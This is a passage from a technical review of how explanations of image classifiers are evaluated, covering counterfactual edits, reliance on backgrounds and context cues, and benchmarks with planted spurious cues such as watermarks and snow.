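The last term is positive whenever people disagree, so the average picture is closer to $p$ than the individual edits typically are. If $p$ is a prototype, averaging makes people's edits look more prototypical than they were, because odd strokes fade and the shape that most people drew remains. If $p$ is the original picture, averaging makes the edits look smaller than they were. The evidence that people make large edits is therefore stronger than it appears, but the evidence that they draw prototypes is weaker. The formula applies to pixel distances, and the effect on the gradient measure is harder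 to predict. Scoring each edit separately and then averaging the scores would have avoided the problem.

The mismatch is also weak evidence about whether the methods were faithful. An edit that means nothing to people can still correctly show that changing a few pixels was enough to change the classifier's label. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) also notes the risk that minimal changes will be meaningless to people. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends staying just across the boundary between two labels, because changes made there mainly affect features that matter to the decision. An image of a helicopter with rotor blades lies far beyond that boundary. The classifier labels it with high confidence, but the image doesn't show which part of the blades the label depended on, or whether it depended on the blades at all.

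People's edits may still be small if measured in parts instead of pixels. Rotor blades, for example, cover many pixels but are a single part. Delaney and colleagues suggest that people look for small differences in meaning instead of small differences in pixels. This is plausible, but they did not count how many parts each person changed.

Digits and doodles have no background, so edits to them cannot be used to test whether a method exposes a classifier's reliance on background cues that people ignore, such as a pond. On photographs, people's edits and a faithful counterfactual could differ because of such cues, and that difference would be much more important than one in the size of the change.

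### Learning from counterfactuals

Another way to evaluate counterfactuals is to see whether people learn from them. The best-known attempt is the bird experiment by Goyal and colleagues. In each session, a participant practised telling two species apart on nine pictures, then took a test on five more from memory. After a mistake in practice, one group saw the counterfactual regions in both birds, a second saw a Grad-CAM map, and a third learned only that the answer was wrong. Test accuracy was 78.8 percent with counterfactuals, 74.3 percent with Grad-CAM and 71.1 percent with neither.

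These differences are too uncertain to rely on. The study had 26 participants, all graduate students in machine learning, who each did about six sessions, for a total of roughly 800 test answers. If the three groups were of equal size, counterfactuals led Grad-CAM by about 12 answers. Goyal and colleagues report that the advantage over no explanation was significant at a confidence level of 87 percent and the advantage over Grad-CAM at 51 percent, where researchers normally require 95. They say the comparison with Grad-CAM needs further study. An even smaller follow-up, with nine people who knew nothing about machine learning, also favored counterfactuals (72.4 percent with them and 61.7 without).

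The regions that the method exchanged lay on the bird 97 percent of the time, and usually near a named part such as the crown or a wing. But the two regions in an exchange showed the same part in only 20 percent of cases. In one example, the method replaced a bird's head with another bird's long legs. By contrast, a person asked how an auklet would have to change to be a cormorant would surely replace its beak with a cormorant's.

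In *Making Heads or Tails* (2022), Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues therefore added a second condition to the search. A separate network estimates which cells of the two pictures show the same part, and the search favours swaps between matching cells. They argue that the explanation remains faithful because the second network does not influence the classifier's predictions. Each swap does have the claimed effect, but if the classifier would also accept a head in place of a wing, the search is now less likely to reveal this. The explanations come closer to human expectations partly because they leave out evidence of how the classifier differs from people.

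Vandenhende and colleagues also repeated the teaching experiment and found that people learned better from swaps of matching parts. To exaggerate the difference, they had chosen pictures on which their method matched parts better than competing methods did. The result supports the claim that matched parts help people learn, but it doesn't show how much they would help on ordinary pictures.

*The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface* (Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook, 2019) describes a much larger study, which used whole drawings as explanations. Its 1,150 participants used QuickDraw, a program that tries to recognise what people draw. Some saw other people's drawings of the same thing, such as more avocados. Others saw similar drawings from different categories, such as pears or potatoes. When the program had failed to recognise a drawing, those who saw examples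 of the right category felt that they understood the program better and rated it as more capable. Examples from other categories did not reliably have this effect, possibly because they surprised people or exposed the program's limits.

This fits the idea that people find typical members of the right category helpful. But the study recorded how well people felt they understood the program, and someone who thinks less of a poor recogniser after seeing a drawing may have learned something true about it. The comparison drawings were also other people's pictures, not altered versions of the user's own, so they weren't strictly counterfactual images. Delaney and colleagues add that users could see examples from as many as three rival categories at once, which may have made the contrast hard to interpret.

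Small samples are a recurring weakness in this literature. Delaney and colleagues describe an experiment on a method called CoCoX that divided 20 experts among ten conditions, and its favourable result among experts comes from two people who each looked at five pictures.

### Judging generated images

Newer methods edit photographs with diffusion models, and their results look far more natural than altered digits. *Explaining in Diffusion* (Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag, 2024) introduced one called DiffEx. A model that can describe pictures first lists attributes, such as beak shape or throat colour. DiffEx then edits each attribute into sample pictures and ranks the attributes by their effect on the classifier. For example, adding a collar makes a pet classifier much more likely to label a picture "dog", though hardly anyone would call a collar essential to being a dog.

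Kazimi and colleagues showed 35 people edited images of birds and asked them to choose, from four options, the attribute that best explained the edit. Participants chose correctly 88.4 percent of the time with DiffEx, 76.5 percent with StylEx, an older generative method, and 53 percent with Grad-CAM. They saw only the edited bird with StylEx and the bird under a heat map with Grad-CAM, but with DiffEx they also saw the name of the attribute, so they could find the answer by reading it. The experiment would need to be repeated without the names to test how well the DiffEx images explain the edits on their own.

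In a second, more informative study by the same group, fifty people rated edits from 1 to 5. The average ratings were 3.4 for birds and 3.7 for faces on whether the edit showed the intended attribute, and 3.2 for both on whether it left everything else unchanged. These ratings are middling, and the second question matters more for an explanation because viewers can mistake an unintended change for a cue.

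The choice of pictures can also make a method look better than it is. *DiG-IN* (2023) had 30 volunteers compare two methods on up to 30 pairs of pictures, excluding every case in which either method failed to raise the classifier's confidence in the new label to 0.8. This is reasonable for comparing how successful edits look, but it doesn't show how often a user would get a successful edit.

Bender and colleagues argue that the field has paid too much attention to realistic images and small changes. They propose three other criteria, adapted from 1990s work on expert systems, and a measure for each.

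Fidelity requires an edit to follow the classifier's main tendencies rather than a local quirk. To test this, the researchers train a second network to imitate the first from a different random start, then count how many of the edits that change the first network's label also change the copy's. For a classifier of blond hair, 97.8 percent of the label changes made by their own method also occurred in the copy, compared with 52 to 80 percent for three earlier methods. The test is good at catching adversarial edits but less suitable as a definition of fidelity, because a quirk that the copy failed to learn is still part of how the original classifier decides.

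Understandability requires the edit to change few things that a person would name. If $\Delta$ lists the changes in attributes such as smile, hair colour and beard, the measure is

$$\text{Sparsity} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of the other } |\Delta_i|}{\text{largest } |\Delta_i|}$$

An edit that changes one attribute by 0.8 and three others by 0.1 each scores 1 − 0.1/0.8, or 0.875. Bender and colleagues prefer one strong change to the mouth over faint changes to unrelated pixels that have the same effect. An edit to rotor blades would score well on this measure, even though it does badly on $L_1$ and $L_2$.

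Sufficiency, in their sense, requires a set of counterfactuals varied enough to act on, and is unrelated to sufficient cues. The measure is one minus the cosine between the attribute changes of two counterfactuals for the same picture. In *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (2024), confining the edits to one region or another of a photograph of a jay produced two different explanations of how it could become a bulbul. A study that compares people's edits with a single counterfactual may therefore find a mismatch when a second counterfactual would have agreed with them.

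Bender and colleagues did not ask people to judge the results. They simulated a user who always knows the truth, let this user correct the classifier's training data on the basis of the counterfactuals, and measured the share of errors that disappeared:

$$\text{Gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy after} - \text{accuracy before}}{\text{error rate before}}$$

Going from 80 to 90 percent accuracy is a gain of one half, because it halves the errors. The researchers prefer this measure, which relies on a simulated user, to human feedback because people may favour explanations that show what they already expect. That is a fair objection to Delaney and colleagues' use of human edits as the standard. But a simulated user never overlooks or misreads a change, so a high gain doesn't show that a real person would have found the flaw.

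Requiring edits to look natural can even prevent a method from testing a cue. Oueslati and colleagues tried to add beards to women in portraits. An earlier method succeeded in 75 percent of cases, as judged by a classifier, and often produced visible artefacts. Their own method succeeded in about 1 percent and left the faces nearly unchanged, because bearded women are rare in its training data. They present this as a strength, but it is a serious drawback for someone who wants to know whether a classifier relies on beards to tell men from women, since the method will hardly ever produce the picture needed to find out.

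## Classifiers that rely on background where people rely on the object

Unlike digits and doodles, photographs have backgrounds. To measure how much a classifier relies on the background, researchers remove it, replace it or add noise to it, and record how much the classifier's accuracy changes. This test uses no explanation method, so its evidence does not depend on whether an attribution map is faithful.

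### Swapping backgrounds

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad categories, such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle. They cut out the objects and made several versions of each picture. The table gives the percentage of correct labels for two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on all of ImageNet and one trained only on photographs from the nine categories. Random guessing would give 11 percent.

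| Object | Background | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on nine categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | unchanged | 96.2 | 96.3 |
| unchanged | from the same category | 82.3 | 89.9 |
| unchanged | from a random category | 76.3 | 75.6 |
| covered with a strip of background | unchanged | 17.8 | 43.6 |

Xiao and colleagues measure reliance on the background by subtracting the third row from the second. Cutting and pasting lowers accuracy in both rows, so the difference reflects only the change of category. The difference is 6.0 points for the first network and 14.3 for the second. Across all the networks tested, it is 6 to 14 points after training on ImageNet and 13 to 22 after training on the nine categories.

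Most of this difference remains unexplained. Narrow categories could account for it, since a pond does not help to tell one duck from another and a network may therefore have to use the object. But when Xiao and colleagues trained networks on 144 narrow categories instead of nine broad ones, the gap shrank by only 2.3 points, and more training data hardly changed it.

For 87.5 percent of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made the classifier output the background's category. This is a worst case, because they searched many backgrounds for each object. Classifiers also labelled about 35 percent of photographs correctly in the original but incorrectly with a random background. Xiao and colleagues say that classifiers need the background for these photographs, which is too strong, because the pasting or the misleading new background may have caused the errors,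 rather than the loss of the old background.

The more accurate networks in the study did better on backgrounds alone, but changing the background misled them less. Fel and colleagues found that agreement with human maps declined among the most accurate networks. These results are compatible because a network can resist misleading backgrounds and still use parts of the object that people don't mark.

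### Newer models

The 2020 figures are out of date, but the effect remains. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) applies the same test to three newly trained encoders for vision-language models. Their accuracy was 11 to 12 points lower with random backgrounds than with backgrounds from the same category.

Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, replaced the contrast between matching and random backgrounds with a scale. A classifier's last layer has a list of weights $u_i$ for each label $i$, and two labels are close if their lists point in similar directions:

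$$D_{ij} = 1 - \frac{u_i \cdot u_j}{\lVert u_i\rVert\,\lVert u_j\rVert}$$

They averaged these distances over ten networks and pasted objects onto backgrounds from labels at every distance. In all 35 models tested, accuracy fell as the distance grew, by about 9 to 19 points from the closest pairs to the furthest. The models included CLIP, which learns from captioned pictures. Accuracy was 12 to 16 points lower for objects on plain or noisy backgrounds than for the original photographs. With the object removed, six representative models still chose the right label out of 1,000 for 13.3 percent of pictures.

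The scale reflects what classifiers treat as similar, and distances based on WordNet gave a different curve. Nobody has tested whether people would find the same pairings strange.

Bersch and colleagues also examined individual patches inside a vision transformer. In some of the network's errors, many patches indicated the correct object, and in 98.7 percent of these cases the correct label was among the top five. A network can therefore contain evidence for the object and still mislabel the image. However, in most of the extra errors at large distances, few patches indicated the object.

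*A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (Li, 2026) shows how much the effect depends on the object. Li pasted eight kinds of object onto eight kinds of background and onto plain grey. The table shows some of the changes in accuracy relative to grey, in percentage points, averaged over 20 classifiers.

| | Sky | Clouds | Grass | Sea | Building |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
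| Airplane | −5.5 | −4.2 | −44.1 | −36.5 | −51.3 |
| Truck | −0.5 | −1.3 | −18.9 | −21.4 | −6.5 |
| Cat | −6.2 | −8.0 | −23.9 | −23.7 | −13.5 |
| Dog | −0.4 | +0.2 | +0.3 | +0.4 | −2.1 |

Classifiers recognized airplanes best against sky and clouds, as expected if they use context. But they also recognized trucks best there, where trucks are never found, and did badly with cats on grass, where cats often are. A background may harm recognition mainly when classifiers associate it with another label, and they may associate sky with few of the other labels. Hardly any background gave better results than grey.

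Li then chose the pairing of objects and backgrounds that was hardest for these 20 classifiers and tested it on other classifiers with new photographs. Their accuracy was 43.7 percent on this pairing and 50.3 percent on random ones. Li included only the 14 classifiers whose accuracy hardly changed when objects were pasted back onto their own backgrounds, so the difference is unlikely to come from the pasting. Most of the difference came from two combinations, airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea.

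Models that answer questions about pictures have similar trouble. In *ORIC* (2025), they did well on questions about objects that fitted the scene, but their scores fell to around 60 out of 100 on questions about objects that did not fit, though the pictures were the same. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports that the best of 15 models correctly answered only 37.1 percent of questions with misleading cues. Its questions came from errors made by GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so they were hard by design, and the figure is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

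### Noise on the object or on the background

Swapping a background removes one scene but adds another. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, avoided this by adding random noise to either the object or its background. They used about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten categories, with outlines drawn by paid workers. If $a_{fg}$ is a network's accuracy with noise on the object, $a_{bg}$ its accuracy with noise on the background, and $\bar a$ the average of the two, its relative foreground sensitivity is

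$$\mathrm{RFS} = \frac{a_{bg} - a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\ 1 - \bar a)}$$

A positive value means that noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background does. The denominator is the largest possible gap between two accuracies with the same average, so that networks with different resistance to noise can be compared. For example, accuracies of 0.90 and 0.80 give 0.1/0.3, or 0.33, while 0.55 and 0.45 give 0.1/1.0, or 0.10.

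On average, networks were more sensitive to the object than to the background, but this was much less true of ResNets trained to resist adversarial examples than of ordinary ones. For ships and birds, noise on the background often did more harm than noise on the object. When Moayeri and colleagues looked for Grad-CAM maps that put little weight on the object, they found maps that highlighted water for ships, and twigs and bird feeders for birds.

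The maps were less useful for comparing networks. Their average overlap with the object outlines was similar across network types, although relative foreground sensitivity differed widely. A study that only compares attribution maps with outlines could therefore miss large differences in what networks use.

### Features that belong to the object and features that accompany it

*Salient ImageNet* asked people which visual features belong to the object, instead of outlining whole objects. The features came from the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples, where each unit tends to respond to a pattern people can recognise. For each of 232 ImageNet categories, the researchers selected the five units that contributed most to the category's score.

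Workers saw the five pictures that activated a unit most strongly, heat maps of where it responded, and versions of the pictures with the pattern exaggerated. They also saw a definition of the category and example photographs. Five workers judged whether each pattern was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. If at least three chose a separate object or the background, the researchers called the feature "spurious". Otherwise they called it "core".

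They classed 160 of the 1,160 features as spurious, and 93 of the 232 categories had at least one. In *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022) extended the work to all 1,000 categories and found that 630 of 5,000 features were spurious. These features were spread across 357 categories, and in 15 categories all five features were spurious.

One of the original categories was "drake", a male duck. An ordinary ResNet-50 labelled 95.4 percent of the drake pictures correctly. Moderate noise on any one spurious feature, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on a core feature, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6. An attribution map that highlighted the water would therefore probably be accurate for this network. But the small effect of noise on the head doesn't show that the network ignores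 the bird, because it may have been able to identify the drake from the rest of its body.

The number of spurious features found depends on the network used to find them, in this case an adversarially trained ResNet. Moayeri and colleagues found that such networks are unusually sensitive to backgrounds, so the count may be too high for ordinary networks. It may also leave out some spurious features, because five features per category is a small sample.

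The workers' judgements also differ from judgements of what is essential, because they said whether a feature was part of the object, not whether anyone would need it to recognise the object. A flame counts as spurious for "matchstick", but Singla and colleagues point out that its glare can hide the match and still be good evidence that there is one. The same feature can also be core for one category and spurious for another. Mountains are core for "valley" because they are part of it, but spurious for "ibex" and "marmot" because they are only in the background.

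### The photographer's tag

A context cue can also be unrelated to the object. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined two classifiers for PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep network, and the other was an older kind of classifier based on Fisher vectors, which summarise the statistics of small patches. Both recognised horses well.

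Layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted the horse and rider for the network, but for the older classifier it highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a small tag with the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the photographs came from Flickr, and those of horses very often carried a copyright watermark. The test pictures had the tags too, so accuracy on them did not reveal that the older classifier relied on the tags.

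Lapuschkin and colleagues then tested what the maps suggested. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the older classifier's evidence for "horse" but hardly affected the network. Adding the tag to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's label from "car" to "horse". This experiment makes the case convincing, because the map alone could have been wrong.

They also sorted the maps of many horse pictures into groups with similar patterns. Two groups centred on the tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones. A third centred on the horse and rider, and a fourth on hurdles and other signs of horse riding. Using the same procedure, they found that the deep network recognised airplanes partly by the padding added at the edges to make pictures square. Researchers who looked at the maps one by one had missed this.

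The tag was easy to spot because it was small, visible and always in a similar place. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* that attribution maps can miss subtler problems, such as a label that changes when the picture is rescaled or shifted.

### How people use context

People usually leave out the background when they mark what matters in an image, but they use it when they recognise objects. Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *When Pigs Fly*, tested how people use background with computer-generated pictures of rooms. The 400 participants in each experiment saw a box marking where the object would appear, viewed the picture for 200 milliseconds, and typed a word for the object.

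People recognised objects, especially small ones, better in their normal surroundings than on plain grey or noise. They did worse when an object floated in the air or stood in an unlikely place. When a small object floated in an unlikely place, they were much less accurate than when it had no context at all. They were also less accurate when an object was made two to four times as large, even though larger objects are normally easier to recognise.

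Bomatter and colleagues also report results for real photographs, which they credit to *Putting visual object recognition in context* (2019). The table gives the percentage of objects that people named correctly. Size is in degrees of visual angle, and a thumb at arm's length covers about two degrees.

| Object size | Normal photograph | Pasted into a fitting scene | Pasted into an unfitting scene | Almost no context |
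|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–1 | 56.0 | 18.8 | 5.9 | 10.1 |
| 1.75–2.25 | 66.8 | 48.6 | 22.3 | 38.9 |
| 3.5–4.5 | 78.9 | 66.0 | 38.8 | 62.0 |
| 7–9 | 88.7 | 70.7 | 59.0 | 77.4 |

Even for the largest objects, people did 11.7 points worse in an unfitting scene than in a fitting one. Pasting alone also made recognition harder, since people had more trouble recognising large objects pasted into fitting scenes than objects with almost no context.

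Xiao and colleagues write that their classifiers appear to rely on backgrounds more than people do, but they tested no people. The gap of 11.7 points is within the range they found for networks trained on ImageNet, though the two can't be compared directly because people saw the images only briefly and could type any word, while the networks' answers fell into nine categories.

Bomatter and colleagues made a fairer comparison by testing people and a network on the same pictures. Their network, CRTNet, processes the object and its surroundings separately and then combines them. It did 21.3 points worse with the largest objects in unfitting scenes than in fitting ones, and its performance dropped more than people's at every object size. This supports Xiao and colleagues to some extent, but CRTNet was designed to use context, so it may not be typical.

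People can even use context when they can't see the object. In *Learning to See the Elephant in the Room* (2022), participants learned new rules about which objects belong in which surroundings, then used those rules to infer what a hidden object was.

### Why scenes are different

When a label names a scene, the object cannot be clearly separated from the background. The walls, table and dishes are all part of a dining room, so replacing its "background" replaces most of what the label describes.

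*Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) shows how much a scene label depends on the whole picture. The vision-language model LLaVA named 96.2 percent of complete scenes correctly, but only 58.6 percent when a single object was left on a masked background. The second figure rose to 85.5 percent if any scene that suited the object counted as correct, so the object usually narrowed down the possible scenes even when LLaVA chose the wrong one. LLaVA named the object itself more accurately without the background (71 percent) than with it (62 percent), but the background helped a second model, InternVL.

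A map that spreads over most of a picture may therefore be right for "dining room" but a warning sign for "duck". This also helps explain why participants in Müller and colleagues' drawing task marked much more of indoor scenes than of pictures of objects.

### Useful and accidental context cues

A context cue is useful if it appears with the object wherever the classifier will be used, and accidental if the two appear together only because of how someone collected the pictures. Water is a useful cue for ducks and hurdles are for horses, while the photographer's tag is accidental. *Salient ImageNet* labels both kinds of cue "spurious".

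A short calculation shows how much weight a useful cue deserves. Suppose a picture shows either a duck or a boot, and let $o$ be the object's appearance and $b$ the background. If appearance and background are independent once we know which object it is, the odds are

$$\frac{P(\text{duck} \mid o,b)}{P(\text{boot} \mid o,b)} = \frac{P(o \mid \text{duck})}{P(o \mid \text{boot})} \times \frac{P(b \mid \text{duck})}{P(b \mid \text{boot})} \times \frac{P(\text{duck})}{P(\text{boot})}$$

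Suppose ducks and boots are equally common, ponds appear nine times as often behind ducks as behind boots, and doormats favour boots by the same factor. If the object is a brown blur that could equally be either, the odds that it is a duck are 9 to 1 with a pond behind it and 1 to 9 on a doormat. If the object is sharp and its appearance favours a duck by 1,000 to 1, the odds are still about 111 to 1 for a duck on the doormat. Context should therefore matter a lot only when the object is unclear.

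People tend to rely more on context when the object is small. Seeing a normal photograph instead of one with almost no context improved their recognition by 45.9 points for the smallest objects and 11.3 points for the largest. The ResNet-50 departed from this pattern on the drakes, since noise on the water sharply lowered its accuracy even though the bird itself was untouched. The problem is that the network depended on the pond when the bird was in plain view, not that it used the pond at all.

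With an accidental cue, the second factor is large in the training pictures but close to 1 everywhere else, so any weight on the cue is a mistake. Tests on pictures from the same collection can't reveal this, so someone has to know or find out how the cue got there.

The calculation also shows why a label for an empty background can be reasonable in one task and wrong in another. An ImageNet classifier must output one of its 1,000 labels, and "drake" may be the best guess for an empty pond. A question-answering model can output "no duck," and a clear view of an empty pond strongly supports that answer. In *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), a vision-language model still reported the missing object in 56 to 65 percent of pictures that showed only its usual context. Training against such errors reduced the figure to between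 12 and 23 percent.

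## Tests with planted cues

Accidental cues are hard to study because researchers usually don't know which ones a classifier has learned. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a cue in the training data, then testing whether an explanation marks it or whether a person who reads the explanation can name it.

The best-known example is a classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues built to test LIME. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier output "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

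Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine learning course looked at ten of a classifier's predictions, eight of which were correct. In the other two, the classifier labelled a husky in snow "wolf" and a wolf without snow "husky". The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it distinguished wolves from huskies. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again.

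| Students (out of 27) who | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| trusted the classifier | 10 | 3 |
| named snow or the background as a cue | 12 | 25 |

The explanations may not account for all of this large change. No group looked at the photographs a second time without explanations. Twelve students had already identified the snow from the two errors, and others might have done so on a second look. Snow is also an easy cue to find, because it fills a clear region of the picture and nobody would mistake it for part of a wolf.

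### Pasted objects and scenes

Planted cues can also test attribution maps without human readers. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, into ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. They used the 100,000 pictures to train two ResNet-50 networks, one to name the object and one to name the scene. Removing the objects lowered the object network's accuracy from 91.1 to 9.7 percent, no better than guessing, and raised the scene network's accuracy slightly, from 94.0 to 95.5 percent. A pasted dog therefore affects the object network's output far more, and a faithful map should give the dog far more weight for that network than for the scene network.

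Nobody knows exactly how much a dog matters to either network, so Yang and Kim test only the difference. If $G(f)$ is the average attribution of the object's pixels in network $f$, on a scale from 0 to 1, the contrast score is

$$\text{contrast} = G(f_{\text{object}}) - G(f_{\text{scene}})$$

Grad-CAM had the highest contrast of the attribution maps. Guided backpropagation, which had also failed the randomised-weights test, tended to show the dog's edges whether or not the network needed the dog to classify the image.

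In another test, Yang and Kim adjusted the pixels of a dog in a scene until a network gave almost the same scores with the dog as without it. Every method except Grad-CAM and the plain input gradient still gave the dog's region much more attribution than the bare scene in over 80 percent of cases. This error is especially misleading because the map marks a recognisable animal, which people will readily accept as a reason for the output.

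Yang and Kim also trained ten scene networks that differed in how many kinds of scene contained dogs. When dogs appeared only in bamboo forests, removing them lowered accuracy on bamboo forests from 97 to 78 percent. When dogs appeared in all ten kinds of scene, accuracy fell only from 95 to 93. Accuracy fell by 14 to 21 points when dogs appeared in six or fewer kinds of scene, but hardly at all when they appeared in more. How often a cue accompanies a label in training is therefore only a rough guide to how much a network uses it.

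### Making the planted cue the only useful one

A network can be accurate without using a planted cue. If every wolf stands in snow, for example, it can get every label right from the wolves alone. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found this problem in an earlier dataset of dogs and birds on matching backgrounds, where a network did well on the animals alone and on the backgrounds alone. Yang and Kim's accuracy figures partly answer this objection, because they show how much each network loses when the object is removed. Zhou and colleagues reply that accuracy may fall because a picture with a piece missing is unlike anything in the training data.

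Their own remedy is to make everything except the planted cue useless for predicting the label. They took photographs of two similar bird species, kept each label with probability $r$ and flipped it otherwise. A classifier that uses only the bird is then right, on average, at most $\max(r, 1-r)$ of the time, which at $r = 0.5$ is no better than tossing a coin. They then altered every picture with one label, and none with the other, by adding a watermark, a blurred border, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted colour or a stripe of noise. A network that scores well at $r = 0.5$ must be using the alteration, because the chance of getting at least 95 percent of 200 test pictures right by guessing is less than 1 in $10^{43}$.

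Seventy percent of the 100 networks they trained passed 95 percent. For these, Zhou and colleagues computed the share of the attribution that fell inside the region $F$ where the alteration could appear:

$$\mathrm{Attr}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_i |s_i|}$$

Here $s_i$ is the attribution of pixel $i$. They included this region for unaltered pictures as well, since a network can treat a missing watermark as evidence for the other label. A perfect map would score 1. The best of the five methods, an approximation of Shapley values, averaged 0.69 on regions that covered an average of 40 percent of the picture, which is about halfway from chance to a perfect score. The methods detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence.

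A score of 1 may be slightly too strict a standard. High accuracy shows that the bird hardly ever changes the label, but a map explains the network's score for that label, which the bird may still raise or lower a little. This could account for some of the shortfall, but it doesn't explain why, for most methods and alterations, the share hardly rose during training as the networks came to depend on the alteration.

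Real classifiers often combine a genuine cue with a false one, which corresponds to values of $r$ between 0.5 and 1. Zhou and colleagues used Shapley values to work out how much credit the alteration $M$ should get relative to the original picture $O$. For a perfect classifier, accuracy is 0.5 with neither, 1 with $M$, and at most $r$ with $O$ alone, so

$$v(M) \ge \tfrac12\big[(1 - 0.5) + (1 - r)\big], \qquad v(O) \le \tfrac12\big[(r - 0.5) + (1 - 1)\big]$$

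The two values add up to one half, so the alteration's share is at least $1.5 - r$. If 80 percent of the labels are genuine ($r = 0.8$), the alteration should still get at least 70 percent of the credit. The Shapley-based maps gave watermarks less credit as $r$ rose, as expected, but did not do this for the other alterations. The comparison is not exact, because the formula divides up accuracy over a whole dataset and the maps divide up the score for one picture.

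*AttributionLab* (2023) tests attribution methods in fully synthetic settings rather than on natural photographs. This gives researchers more control, but the images and networks are much simpler than real ones.

### False cues that the user does not suspect

In all these tests, the researchers knew which cue to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help someone who doesn't know the cue. They trained networks to estimate bone age from X-rays of hands, to grade arthritis from X-rays of knees, and to recognise ten breeds of dog. In each task, they tied one label to a planted cue (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background).

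To confirm that a network relied on the cue, the researchers added the cue to pictures that the network had given other labels. The network counted as relying on it if more than 85 percent of the pictures switched to the label tied to the cue. A network counted as "normal" if fewer than 10 percent switched, whatever the cue and label.

They tested four attribution methods: the input gradient, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients of 50 noisy copies of the picture) and integrated gradients (which adds up the gradients as a blank picture turns into the real one). They used a measure of visual similarity to compare each map of a tagged picture with an ideal map that marked only the tag. They regard scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and more than 0.75 as high. The table gives the similarity first for networks that relied on the tag, then for normal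 networks.

| Method | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the first number in each cell that the methods can detect a visible cue when the user knows about it. The second number makes this much less reassuring. For dogs, the input gradient resembled the ideal map slightly more when the network ignored the tag than when it relied on it. Areas that are dark in both maps probably raise both numbers without showing anything about the tag. Even so, someone who saw the tag highlighted on one of these maps could not safely conclude that the network used it.

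The blurred background was harder to find. Similarity to the ideal map was between 0.13 and 0.35 for every method and task, even though the researchers knew what to look for.

A user who doesn't suspect the tag may only look at pictures without one. To simulate this, Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of faulty and normal networks on untagged pictures. They reasoned that if the maps are alike, nothing will alert the user. For guided backpropagation the maps were fairly similar (0.64 to 0.75). For the other three methods the similarity was only 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak on their scale, so the maps did differ. But a user usually has no normal network to compare with, and no map of an untagged picture can highlight a tag.

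They also ran a study in which 200 people rated, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Half received a warning about possible false cues. Some saw SmoothGrad maps, and some saw the training pictures that most influenced the prediction. Others saw the results of TCAV, which measures how strongly a label's score responds to a concept that the user defines with example pictures. A control group saw only the predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

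| Explanation | Normal, no warning | Faulty, no warning | Normal, warning | Faulty, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who had received a warning and saw TCAV results rejected the faulty classifier. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is effective for people who don't know the cue. This is slightly too harsh. Without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV results rated the faulty classifier a point lower than the normal one, while the control group rated both the same. The explanations made people hesitate, but a median rating of 3 would not have kept anyone from using the classifier. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also disputes the conclusion. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation when the cue is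 unknown, and argues that some may be effective.

### Synthetic animals

In a picture of a wolf in snow, the snow is the only false cue and is easy to see. For *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) designed a harder test with several cues in the same place. They generated pictures of two imaginary animals made of eight blocks, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in whether one pair of legs sits inwards or outwards. Where the legs were ambiguous, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue, so colour helped a classifier. The shape of the blocks also correlated with the species, but only where the legs already identified it. Posture and background colour were unrelated to the species.

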